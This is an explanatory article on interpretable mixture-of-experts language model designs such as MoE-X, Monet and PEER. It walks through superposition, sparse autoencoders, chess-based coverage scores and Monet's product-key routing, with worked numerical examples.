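# Interpretable mixture-of-experts architectures: MoE-X, Monet and other designs for experts that carry one concept each

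## What problem are monosemantic experts meant to solve?

Interpretable mixture-of-experts architectures are language model designs meant to have internal parts that a person can interpret directly. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Training sets its billions of numerical parameters automatically, so an engineer can look up any parameter's value without knowing what it does. Interpretable mixture-of-experts designs split a layer of the model into many parallel networks, called experts, and run only a few of them on each token. Their designers hope that each expert, or each unit inside an expert, will learn to represent a single concept. Researchers call such a part monosemantic.

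### Feed-forward layers and their neurons

Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between token positions. Feed-forward layers process each position separately and hold about two-thirds of the parameters, according to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020).

Inside the model each token is a vector *x*, a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers. With small constant terms left out, a feed-forward layer with *D* neurons computes

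$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sigma(k_i\cdot x)\,v_i$$

Each term of the sum is one neuron. The product of *k_i* and *x* measures how well the token matches the neuron's input pattern. The function σ is often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, so a neuron that matches poorly adds nothing to the result. Otherwise, the neuron adds its output vector *v_i*, scaled by the strength of the match.

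Geva and colleagues tested whether people can recognise these patterns. They picked 160 neurons at random from a 16-layer model with 4,096 neurons per layer, and showed graduate students the 25 text fragments that activated each one most. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron fired on text ending in a range of times, and another on passages about television shows.

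They also found 3.6 patterns per neuron on average. Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. An observer who sees this neuron fire learns little about what the model is processing. An engineer who switches it off to suppress Korean will also disturb the model's handling of citations.

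The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has neurons. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The networks kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but kept more than two, in overlapping directions, when features were rare.

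For example, a model can store five features in two dimensions by giving each a direction of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. The reading for each feature is the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, at strength 1, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. Subtracting 0.31 from each and setting negative results to zero leaves only feature 1, reduced to 0.69. If features 1 and 3 occur together, both at strength 1, the same procedure removes both and leaves a positive reading for feature 2, which is absent. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely coincide. Most properties of text are rare enough for this. Few sentences are in Korean, and fewer still contain both Korean and an HTTP request.

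Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a layer can have a non-overlapping direction for every feature and still have polysemantic neurons, if those directions do not line up with the neurons. Giving a model enough room for all its features may therefore leave its neurons as hard to interpret as before.

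### Reading the model afterwards

The best-known remedy leaves the model as it is and adds a tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, which researchers train on the first one's activations (the numbers its neurons produce). It rewrites an activation vector *a* as a sum over a large dictionary of directions *d_i*:

$$a \approx b+\sum_i f_i(a)\,d_i$$

Here *b* is a constant vector and *f_i(a)* is the strength of feature *i*, which a ReLU keeps at zero or above. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, plus a penalty on the total strength of the features, so that only a few are active for any one token. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. They used 8 billion samples of its activations to build dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. They focused on the one with 4,096 features and argued that its typical feature was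 interpretable, while the neurons were not.

One complaint about sparse autoencoders is that they reconstruct a model's activations imperfectly. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that published autoencoders for middle layers of two open models captured about 70% of the variance in the feed-forward output of Google's Gemma-2-2B and 59% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The error is partly systematic. Engels and Smith (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its size. A model run on the reconstructions predicts text less well, and Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, object that the errors cascade through its later representations.

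The other complaint is that the dictionary may miss features that the model uses. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) raise it in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, which introduces MoE-X. A dictionary can also contain features that the model does not have. Ye and colleagues found that most features in transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that imitate a whole feed-forward layer, had no close counterpart among the layer's own neurons. That result is ambiguous because, if superposition is real, individual neurons are the wrong basis for comparison, and a mismatch could mean that the transcoder recovered features that can't be seen in individual neurons.

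In a control experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers fixed part of an autoencoder at its random starting values, or let it change only slightly, and trained the rest as usual. They then tested how well a language model could predict when a feature fires from a written description of it. The predictions scored 0.87 for the constrained autoencoders and 0.90 for the fully trained ones. Readable features are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features used by the model being studied.

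Ye and colleagues also tested ordinary neurons, using a classifier that had to detect a concept such as sentiment from the units' activations. On Gemma, its accuracy was 0.846 with autoencoder features and 0.827 with the model's neurons. On Llama, the figures were 0.879 and 0.876. Neurons may therefore be better units than the example with the Korean text suggests. But transformers with random weights scored 0.798 and 0.837 on the same test, so the test may not separate good units from bad ones very well. A redesigned network has to beat both ordinary neurons and sparse autoencoders, on a measure that can tell them apart.

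Instead of using a separate tool, one can train a network whose own units are readable, so that nothing needs to be reconstructed. An early attempt was softmax linear units, a 2022 activation function in which strong activations damp weaker ones in the same layer. Yang and colleagues list it among the attempts that compromised performance. Park and colleagues cite two others from 2023. Codebook features restrict a model's internal state to a sum of a few vectors from a learned list, and Backpack models build each prediction from several "sense" vectors per word.

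### The mixture-of-experts layer

Monet and MoE-X start from a component that was already in wide use. A mixture-of-experts layer normally takes the place of the feed-forward layer in a transformer. It contains *N* experts, each a feed-forward network with its own weights, and a router that scores them for each token. In the form that Mu and Lin (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts*, describe as the most common, the router is a linear function followed by a selection step:

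$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{i\in K} g_i\,E_i(x),\qquad g_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j\in K}e^{s_j}},\qquad s_i=w_i\cdot x$$

The router multiplies the token's vector *x* by a learned vector *w_i* for each expert, which gives a raw score *s_i*. It keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores, the set *K*, and rescales their scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights are the routing scores *g_i*. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts *E_i* return. (Some models rescale first and select afterwards.)

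In a layer with four experts, two of them active per token, the token "benzene" might receive raw scores of 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0. The router keeps experts 1 and 3, which have the highest scores. The exponentials of their scores are 7.39 and 2.72, and dividing each by their sum gives routing scores of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 returns the vector (1, 0) and expert 3 returns (0, 2), the layer outputs the weighted sum (0.73, 0.54). Experts 2 and 4 do not run for this token, though they may for the next.

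Leaving some experts idle lets a model grow without a matching rise in computation per token, which is the whole reason for the design. The layer in the example stores four experts but runs only two for each token. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, has 47 billion parameters and uses 13 billion of them for each token, according to Mu and Lin, who also say that Google's Switch Transformer trained seven times as fast as a comparable model without experts. These layers were not designed to be interpretable. Their training usually includes an extra term that spreads tokens evenly over the experts to keep computation efficient. Park and colleagues also argue that with only a handful of experts in a layer, each one has to cover unrelated subjects.

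Elhage and colleagues nevertheless predicted early on that mixture-of-experts models would show less superposition than ordinary ones. An ordinary layer computes every neuron for every token, so sharing neurons among features saves computation. If idle neurons require no computation, a model can give each feature its own neuron. A 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The closest evidence is in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025), which reports that models are more monosemantic when they activate a smaller share of their experts.

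### Monosemantic experts and monosemantic neurons

The phrase "monosemantic experts" covers two different aims, and the literature often runs them together.

Park and colleagues interpret Monet at the level of whole experts, by looking at which ones the router picks. They give each layer 262,144 experts so that each one can be very narrow. One expert in their 1.4-billion-parameter model, labeled "Chemical Compounds", receives high routing scores on the letters in HClO and SO2. The label fits a little loosely, because the expert also scores high on "Formula F1" and "Formula F2", which look like names for test mixtures rather than compounds. Whether that counts as one concept depends on how broad a concept the reader will accept, and the same difficulty arises with any architecture.

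MoE-X has eight experts in a layer, too few to cover the subject matter of a language with one concept each. Yang and colleagues instead treat the neuron inside the expert as the unit that should carry one concept. In their main chess experiment, each expert has 2,048 neurons, and they analyze each neuron's activation multiplied by its expert's routing score.

A model can achieve one of these aims without the other, so a good score for its neurons is not evidence about its experts. An expert that handles only chemistry could contain 2,000 neurons that each respond to a mix of acids, solvents and laboratory glassware. An expert could also be polysemantic even if each of its neurons represents one concept, for example if one neuron represents Korean and another represents HTTP requests. The two aims coincide only when each expert is a single neuron, as in PEER, an earlier design that Monet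 builds on. Deleting a body of knowledge from Monet means removing experts, while in MoE-X the natural target is a set of neurons, possibly spread across all eight experts.

### What "by construction" can mean

MoE-X, which Yang and colleagues call "intrinsically interpretable", does not guarantee that each concept gets its own unit. An architecture can make this easier by supplying many units and activating few, and the training loss can add some reward for it. But training still mainly minimises errors in predicting the next token, so it will produce a unit shared between concepts if that predicts better.

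Before they settled on sparse autoencoders, Bricken and colleagues tried to build monosemantic models by forcing activations to be sparse during training, in the extreme case with only one neuron active at a time. Allowing only one active neuron rules out superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with a toy model that has one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, only one of which occurs at a time. Each feature has a different correct next token.

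If the neuron fires on A alone, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time, with zero loss. The rest of the time it must guess among three tokens, with a loss of ln 3, or 1.10, so the average loss is 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or 0.69. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes of architecture cannot make a language model fully monosemantic. In their view, the argument does not apply to sparse autoencoders because they are trained on squared error, under which sharing a unit need not bring any advantage.

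The toy model doesn't fully support this conclusion, because it has fewer neurons than features. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss would drop to zero and sharing neurons could not lower it further. Monet and MoE-X in effect rely on this, since they have far more units than an ordinary layer that uses similar compute. Nobody knows how many features a language model needs, so nobody can say in advance how many units would be enough. Even with enough units, the loss would only stop rewarding sharing, not penalise it.

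## Why should wide layers with few active neurons separate concepts?

The argument for expecting interpretable units from Monet and MoE-X is that a mixture-of-experts layer is both wide and sparsely active. A wide layer has room for every feature to have its own neuron, and when few neurons are active at once, the features present in a token interfere less with one another. Yang and colleagues can show algebraically that a mixture-of-experts layer is wide and sparsely active, but they only hypothesize that these properties help separate features.

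### Room and interference

A rough calculation shows how width and sparse activity reduce the overlap between features. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons, and each of two unrelated features switches on 100 of them at random. On average the features share 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 neurons, all of them polysemantic. If each feature switches on only 10 neurons, the average overlap drops to 0.1, so most pairs of features share no neurons. Doubling the width halves the overlap, and halving the number of neurons per feature cuts it to a quarter. Training doesn't place features at random, but the calculation gives the direction of both effects.

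Shi and colleagues review a related theoretical result. For one fixed linear map to recover the values of whichever features are present, the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number present at once. With more complex decoders, the width only needs to grow roughly in proportion to that number. But a person who reads a layer one neuron at a time is using about the simplest linear map possible.

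The word "sparse" can mislead here because it describes both features and activations. Sparse features are each rare in the data, which encourages superposition. Activations are sparse when few neurons are on at once, and this should discourage superposition because a feature spread over many neurons needs all of them on. Engineers can't do much about how rare features are in text, but they can change how many neurons are active.

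### A test with known features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested this on small networks where they knew the features in advance. They mixed 512 artificial features into 64 numbers, with about eight features present at a time, and trained a network with one hidden layer to recover all 512 values. To score a neuron, they divided its response to the feature that activates it most by the sum of its responses to all features. They called the neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

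Wider layers had more monosemantic neurons. Extra width also lowered the loss up to about 512 neurons, one per feature. Beyond that, the loss barely changed, and adding neurons mostly just increased the number of monosemantic ones.

Width made separation possible but did not guarantee it. Networks with 1,024 neurons, trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step), reached the same loss with very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In one, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one monosemantic neuron. Because the losses were equal, the training objective did not favour this network over the uninterpretable ones.

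Sparse activity led neurons to represent separate concepts. Jermyn and colleagues started each neuron's bias (its constant term) at about −1, so no neuron fired at first and later only a fairly strong match could activate one. Networks that started this way became highly monosemantic at every learning rate the researchers tried, with about the same loss. On a harder task, computing absolute values, the negative starting bias was not enough by itself.

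Some polysemantic neurons remained even in the cleanest networks. Their number grew with the size of the input vector, from 33 when the input had 32 numbers to 65 when it had 64 and 130 when it had 128. The method also failed when too many features were present at once. With about 128 present in a 64-number input, almost no neurons were monosemantic. Nobody knows how many features a token carries inside a language model, so it is hard to say whether real models exceed this limit.

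A wider layer also needs more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce this by deleting connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary dense layers did better for the same compute. A mixture of experts keeps the connections and saves computation by skipping whole groups of neurons.

### A mixture of experts as one wide layer

The claim that such a layer is wide and sparse is exact. Let the column *a_j* hold the activations of the *D* neurons in expert *j*, and let the matrix *V_j* hold their output vectors as its columns. The expert then returns *V_j a_j*. The layer multiplies this by the routing score *g_j*, which is zero for every expert that the router did not select, and adds up the results:

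$$\mathrm{MoE}(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N} g_j\,V_j a_j=\sum_{j=1}^{N} V_j\,(g_j a_j)=\begin{bmatrix}V_1 & \cdots & V_N\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}g_1a_1\\ \vdots\\ g_Na_N\end{bmatrix}=Vz$$

Each expert's routing score is a single number, so scaling the expert's activations by it gives the same result as scaling its output. The sum over experts can then be written as one product of the experts' matrices, placed side by side, and their scaled activations, stacked into a vector *z*. This is the formula for an ordinary feed-forward layer with *N* × *D* neurons, whose activations are the entries of *z*.

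The "benzene" example has four experts, with routing scores of 0.73 for expert 1 and 0.27 for expert 3. Suppose each expert has two neurons, with output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the activations are (1, 0) in expert 1 and (0, 2) in expert 3, the stacked vector *z* is (0.73, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.54, 0, 0). Multiplying it by *V* gives (0.73, 0.54), the same output as before. Experts 2 and 4 did not run, so their entries in *z* are zeros.

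The main chess version of MoE-X has eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, which make a layer 16,384 neurons wide. Two experts run for each token, so at least 12,288 neurons are at zero. A dense layer with the same number of active parameters has 4,096 neurons.

The identity describes what the layer computes, but a trained model may not use the layer as it would an ordinary wide one. The zeros come in blocks, and every neuron in a selected expert may still be on. Yang and colleagues give this as one reason why standard mixtures of experts fall short of the ideal. Another is that the router is trained for prediction, regardless of whether the neurons it selects are readable. The blocks also reduce the useful width. If tokens about plural nouns go to several experts, each of those experts needs its own neuron for plurals.

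Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue in *RouterInterp* that routing may even favour experts that mix subjects. Unrelated subjects rarely occur together, so an expert that handles both tax law and bird names can use the same neurons for both, with less interference than in an expert devoted to tax law alone. Load balancing may add to the mixing, because a small training batch may cover few subjects, and a loss that spreads its tokens over all the experts will split each subject between them. The argument is about whole experts, and Lasy and colleagues support it with measurements on trained models. If it is right, it also weakens the case for monosemantic neurons, since an expert could benefit from using one neuron for several subjects.

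### Superposition in toy mixtures of experts

Chaudhari and colleagues studied how routing affects networks that only have to copy their input. The input is a list of *n* features, each zero with a fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each expert *e* compresses the list to *m* numbers with a matrix *W^e*, expands them with its transpose, adds a constant to each entry and applies a ReLU. A router picks *k* experts, and training minimises the squared difference between the input and the weighted sum of their reconstructions.

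Their measure of superposition is the number of features per dimension. The column of *W^e* that belongs to a feature has a length near 1 if the expert stores that feature and near 0 if it doesn't. Adding up the squares of all the entries in *W^e* therefore roughly counts the stored features. An expert that stores ten features in five dimensions scores 2, and any score above 1 means superposition. For a whole model the formula is

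$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{e} p_e\,\frac{\lVert W^e\rVert_F^2}{m}$$

where the double bars with subscript *F* stand for the square root of that sum of squares, and *p_e* is how much the model uses expert *e*.

In the main comparison, every model had 100 features to store and 20 dimensions in total. One was dense, and the others had 4, 10 or 20 experts, of which 1, 2 or 5 were active. The dense model had the most features per dimension, and models with more experts had fewer.

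Part of that fall may come from the formula. If *p_e* is the chance that the router selects expert *e*, these chances add up to *k*, so dividing by *k* gives a proper average. But Chaudhari and colleagues also describe *p_e* as the expert's average routing score. Those scores add up to 1, so dividing by *k* would make the models with 10 and 20 experts look less superposed than they are. This does not affect the gap between the dense model and the one with four experts, because *k* is 1 there.

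They conclude that the share of experts that are active is what matters, but neither of their main experiments isolates its effect. The comparison above kept the share between 20% and 25%. The other experiment used tiny models with two or three features and one to three experts, always with one expert active. Features overlapped less in models with more experts, but those models had more parameters as well as a smaller active share.

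The mixtures of experts had less superposition than the dense model, but they all reproduced their input less accurately. This gap narrowed as experts were added. Some experts also had only overlapping features. In 100 models with ten experts each, trained from an ordinary random start, 461 of the 1,000 experts had no feature free of overlap.

Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" to mean low superposition, so their results don't bear directly on neurons. The compressed numbers in their networks pass through no activation function, so nothing aligns features with single dimensions, even where the features don't overlap. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) provides more direct evidence about neurons in trained language models. It reports that a single neuron in an expert often detected a concept about as well as a larger group did.

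### Two scores based on chess

Testing the argument on a real transformer requires a list of concepts that its neurons should represent. Nobody has such a list for English, but one can be made for chess. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright et al., 2024) used a model trained on game records such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". The records don't include the board, but the model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and a simple classifier can recover the position from its activations. The 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece give 768 yes-or-no properties, such as "there is a white knight on f3".

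Both of their scores treat a unit as a detector, which is on when its activation exceeds some fraction *t* of the highest value it ever reaches. The unit can be a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder. Suppose a white knight stands on f3 in 100 of 1,000 positions, and a neuron is on in 80 positions, 60 of which have the knight. Its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, is 60/80 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of knights it catches, is 60/100 = 0.6. The F1 score combines the two:

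$$F_1=\frac{2\times 0.75\times 0.6}{0.75+0.6}=0.67$$

Coverage takes the best F1 that any single unit achieves for each property, and averages these over the set *G* of properties:

$$\mathrm{Coverage}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\;\max_{t,\,i}\;F_1(\text{unit } i \text{ at threshold } t;\ g)$$

The reconstruction metric combines predictions from multiple units. Karvonen and colleagues use 1,000 games to find every unit with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. In 1,000 other games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its high-precision units is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board against the true one, averaged over positions.

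Coverage and reconstruction can differ a lot. Suppose five neurons each detect the knight on f3 without false alarms, but each in a different fifth of the positions where it occurs. Each neuron has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so the best F1, which counts towards coverage, is only 0.33. Together the neurons find the knight every time, which counts towards reconstruction. Coverage is therefore closer to the idea of one neuron per concept.

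On chess, Karvonen and colleagues' best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 for coverage and 0.85 for reconstruction. Autoencoders for a model with random weights scored 0.11 and 0.01, so the scores depend on what the model has learned. Linear classifiers trained on the labelled positions scored 0.98 on both, so the model clearly has the information. Most of the shortfall in coverage comes from properties that no single unit matches.

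Neither score can detect a concept that nobody listed, so a neuron that responds only to a weak pawn structure would get no credit, just like a neuron that responds to five unrelated things. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics depend on what researchers think to include. Coverage is also lenient, because it counts only the best unit for each property. A layer could score 1 with 768 perfect neurons and thousands of unreadable ones. Adding units can raise the score but never lower it, which matters when comparing layers of different widths. Common properties are also easy to score on, because a neuron that is always active gets an F1 of 0.67 for any property that holds in half of all positions.

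### Wider and sparser layers on chess

Yang and colleagues used coverage to test the effects of width and sparsity before they designed MoE-X. They trained 8-layer transformers on chess records, with one character per token, and scored the feed-forward neurons in the sixth layer. A feed-forward layer's width is the length of the token vector times a multiplier, usually 4. In one series of models, they kept the multiplier at 4 and lengthened the vector, which gave 256 to 2,048 neurons. In the other, they kept the vector at 512 numbers and raised the multiplier from 2 to 16, which gave 1,024 to 8,192 neurons.

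Coverage rose in both series, but for a given model size it rose more with the multiplier than with the length of the token vector. This suggests that width explains the gain better than overall size does, since a longer token vector enlarges every part of the model. The widest layer, with 8,192 neurons, reached 0.53, compared with 0.45 for a model with 2,048 neurons per layer and a sparse autoencoder of 4,096 features.

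That comparison is weaker evidence for width than it looks. The wide layer had twice as many units to choose the best from, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders with 8,192 features score higher than those with 4,096. Their best autoencoder scored 0.48, which closes part of the gap. Yang and colleagues describe the two set-ups as similar in total parameters, but by the dimensions they give, the wide model has about 75 million weights, compared with 25 million for the narrow model and 4 million for one autoencoder.

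Yang and colleagues made the layer sparser by replacing GELU with ReLU or by keeping only the few strongest activations. GELU, the usual activation function, almost never outputs exactly zero. Coverage usually improved, with larger gains in larger models. However, the sparsest setting was not always the best, and they found the right level hard to identify. One possible reason is that a full chessboard makes 32 of the 768 properties true at once, so a layer that allows fewer than 32 active neurons can't give each piece its own neuron.

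In their later experiments, however, a dense layer of 4,096 neurons scored 0.312 on coverage with ReLU and 0.356 with GELU, so ReLU's additional zeros did not help there. MoE-X scored 0.428, below the 0.53 reached by the dense layer with half its nominal width. Those two scores come from separate experiments, but they give no sign that adding width through experts helps as much as widening a dense layer.

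### Features that move out of sight

Sparse activity could also make neurons look cleaner by pushing some features to where nobody is looking. This worry comes from an earlier redesign, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tested in models of up to 50 billion parameters. Their activation function multiplies each neuron's input by its share in a softmax over the whole layer:

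$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

It turns (4, 1, 4, 1) into roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A feature concentrated in one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its size.

The neurons became easier to interpret. Evaluators who didn't know which model a neuron came from read the text that activated it most and judged whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% to about 60% in models of 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

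But with this change alone, the models performed like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues restored the performance by adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. They later realised that this step could undo the suppression. If a token contains only features that are spread over many neurons, all the activations are small, and the normalisation enlarges them again. The model could therefore keep using those features while the neurons seemed interpretable when read before the normalisation.

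They checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". One researcher sorted about a thousand text examples by whether they fitted that description. After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The test was informal and covered only one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples were which. But performance also fell when spread-out features were suppressed and recovered when they could pass through, which fits the same explanation.

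ReLU experts partly block this route, because a neuron with a negative input outputs exactly zero, which no later step can enlarge. Weak positive activations can still carry other features. Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure because a neuron that is monosemantic when it fires strongly may not be when it fires weakly. The chess scores only partly avoid this problem. Their thresholds range from zero to 90% of a neuron's maximum activation, and at any threshold above zero the detector ignores activations below it.

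## How does Monet build 262,144 experts in each layer?

Park and colleagues want far more experts than an ordinary mixture of experts has, so that none has to cover unrelated concepts. Storage limits how many a layer can have. In a model whose token vectors hold 2,048 numbers, an ordinary feed-forward layer has 8,192 neurons and about 34 million weights. A layer with 262,144 experts of that size would need almost 9 trillion weights. Monet avoids this because its experts have only 12 to 24 neurons each, depending on the size of the model, and share their weights.

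### One-neuron experts

Tiny experts were already the basis of PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval), a layer design that He introduced in *Mixture of A Million Experts* (2024), five months before Monet. Each PEER expert is a single neuron, the same as one term in the sum that an ordinary feed-forward layer computes. The purpose was to make models more efficient, not more readable. It rests on a scaling law, an equation that earlier researchers had fitted to the results of many training runs:

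$$L = c+\left(\frac{r}{G^{\gamma}}+a\right)\frac{1}{P^{\alpha}}+\frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

*L* is the loss, *P* the total number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *G* the number of active experts. The other letters are constants. Raising *G* lowers the loss, and *G* equals the active parameters divided by the parameters in one expert. Active parameters account for most of the compute, so the way to raise *G* without using much more compute is to shrink the experts. The smallest possible expert is a single neuron.

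He tested this by replacing the feed-forward layer in the middle of a transformer with a PEER layer of 1,048,576 experts, 128 of them active per token. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower is better. With equal training compute, the PEER model reached 16.45 on a collection of web text, against 17.12 for a model with 128 large experts in that layer and 18.31 for a dense one. In another series, he kept 128 experts active while raising the total from about 16,000 to 65,000, 262,000 and a million, and perplexity fell from 23.47 to 22.55, 21.47 and 20.64. Even with a million experts, almost all of them were in use.

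### Finding an expert by row and column

PEER uses a search method called product keys so that its router doesn't have to compare each token with a million separate vectors, which would take far more computation than running the 128 neurons the router selects. The method comes from *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019), which used it for a lookup memory, a layer that stores fixed vectors instead of neurons. A 12-layer transformer with one such memory predicted text slightly better than a 24-layer transformer without it, and ran twice as fast.

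The method arranges the experts in a grid, here with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. Each row and each column has a learned vector. An expert's key, the vector that the router compares with the token, is its row's vector followed by its column's vector. The router turns the token into a query of the same length, then scores the rows with the first half of the query and the columns with the second half. The dot product of the query and a key is the sum of the dot products of their halves, so an expert's score is its row's score plus its column's score.

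To find the *k* best experts, the router takes the *k* best rows and the *k* best columns, adds the row score to the column score for each of the *k*² combinations, and keeps the *k* highest totals. Suppose three rows score 3, 1 and 0, three columns score 2, 1.5 and −1, and *k* is 2. The two best rows and two best columns give four candidates, with scores of 5, 4.5, 3 and 2.5. The router keeps the experts that scored 5 and 4.5, which are both in row 1.

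This shortcut gives the same answer as a full search. If a row is not among the *k* best, at least *k* other rows score higher. In any column, the experts in those *k* rows score higher than the expert in the weaker row, so that expert can't be among the *k* best. The same holds for columns. For a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, Lample and colleagues estimate that the search takes about a thousand times fewer operations than comparing the query with every key. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), which uses product keys for larger memories, avoids faster approximate searches because they depend on an index of the keys, which would need constant rebuilding as training changes the keys.

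Product keys make it fast to find experts, but storing them still takes a lot of memory. A one-neuron expert at a width of 2,048 has 2 × 2,048 = 4,096 weights, so 1,048,576 such experts have 4.3 billion parameters in a single layer. Park and colleagues calculate that a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would need another 103 billion for its experts if every layer had this many. They also point out that earlier designs with very large numbers of experts put them only in certain layers, which leaves the knowledge in the other layers inaccessible.

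### Storing halves and pairing them

Each Monet layer stores only half-experts, 512 of one kind and 512 of another. Any half-expert of one kind can combine with any of the other to form a complete expert, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Park and colleagues tried two ways of splitting an expert in half.

Horizontal decomposition cuts between an expert's input weights and its output weights. A bottom half *i* consists of a matrix *U_i*, which holds the input patterns of *m* neurons, and a top half *j* consists of a matrix *V_j*, which holds *m* output vectors. With constant terms *b*, the expert in row *i* and column *j* computes

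$$E_{ij}(x)=V_j\,\sigma(U_i x+b^1_i)+b^2_j$$

where σ is ReLU followed by squaring.

In the model with 1.4 billion parameters, a token vector holds 2,048 numbers and an expert has 16 neurons. Each half-expert then has 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 weights, and the 1,024 half-experts in a layer have 33.6 million in total (34.6 million with the constants). If the layer stored its 262,144 experts separately, at 65,536 weights each, it would need 17.2 billion weights.

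| Layer, at a width of 2,048 | Experts | Neurons per expert | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary feed-forward layer | none | 8,192 in the layer | 34 million |
| PEER | 1,048,576 | 1 | 4.3 billion |
| Monet's experts, if stored separately | 262,144 | 16 | 17.2 billion |
| Monet | 262,144 | 16 | 34 million |

The table leaves out the routers. Monet's experts have as many weights as an ordinary feed-forward layer because 512 bottom halves of 16 neurons each make 8,192 neurons, the usual four times the width of the token vector. The same is true of the two other models that Park and colleagues trained, with 850 million and 4.1 billion parameters. If the number of neurons per expert is fixed, doubling the number of half-experts doubles the weights and quadruples the number of experts, so storage grows with the square root of the number of experts.

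### Scoring the pairs

Monet scores rows and columns much as PEER does, but leaves out the last selection. It keeps the best bottom halves and the best top halves and uses every combination of them. A softmax turns the scores of the surviving bottom halves into positive weights *g*¹ that add up to 1, and another does the same for the top halves, giving *g*². The routing score of an expert is the product of the two:

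$$g_{ij}=g^1_i\,g^2_j$$

With the row and column scores used above, the two selected rows receive weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the two selected columns 0.62 and 0.38. Multiplying the row and column weights gives the four pairs routing scores of 0.55, 0.33, 0.07 and 0.05. A softmax over the four summed scores would give the same numbers, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. PEER would drop the two lowest-scoring experts, but Monet runs all four.

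Monet does this several times in parallel. The 1.4-billion-parameter model has eight heads per layer, each with its own scores for every half-expert. All heads share the same half-experts, and the layer adds up their results.

### Adding up pairs without computing them

If each head keeps 32 half-experts of each kind, it uses 1,024 pairs, and eight heads use up to 8,192. Running these experts one at a time would take about 540 million multiplications per token. Monet needs only about 34 million, because the sum over pairs splits into two smaller sums. For one head, without the constants,

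$$\sum_i\sum_j g^1_i\,g^2_j\,V_j\,\sigma(U_i x)=\sum_j g^2_j\,V_j\left(\sum_i g^1_i\,\sigma(U_i x)\right)$$

The activations σ(*U_i x*) are the same for every top half, so the layer can compute them once, take their weighted average, and then apply the output weights.

A small case shows that nothing is lost. Suppose each half-expert has one neuron. The two bottom halves have activations 3 and 1 and weights 0.75 and 0.25. The top halves have output vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and weights 0.6 and 0.4. The four pairs have routing scores of 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10, and adding up their outputs gives

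$$0.45\,(3,0)+0.30\,(0,3)+0.15\,(1,0)+0.10\,(0,1)=(1.5,\ 1.0)$$

In the new order, the layer first averages the activations (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5) and then multiplies the result by 0.6 and 0.4, which gives (1.5, 1.0) again.

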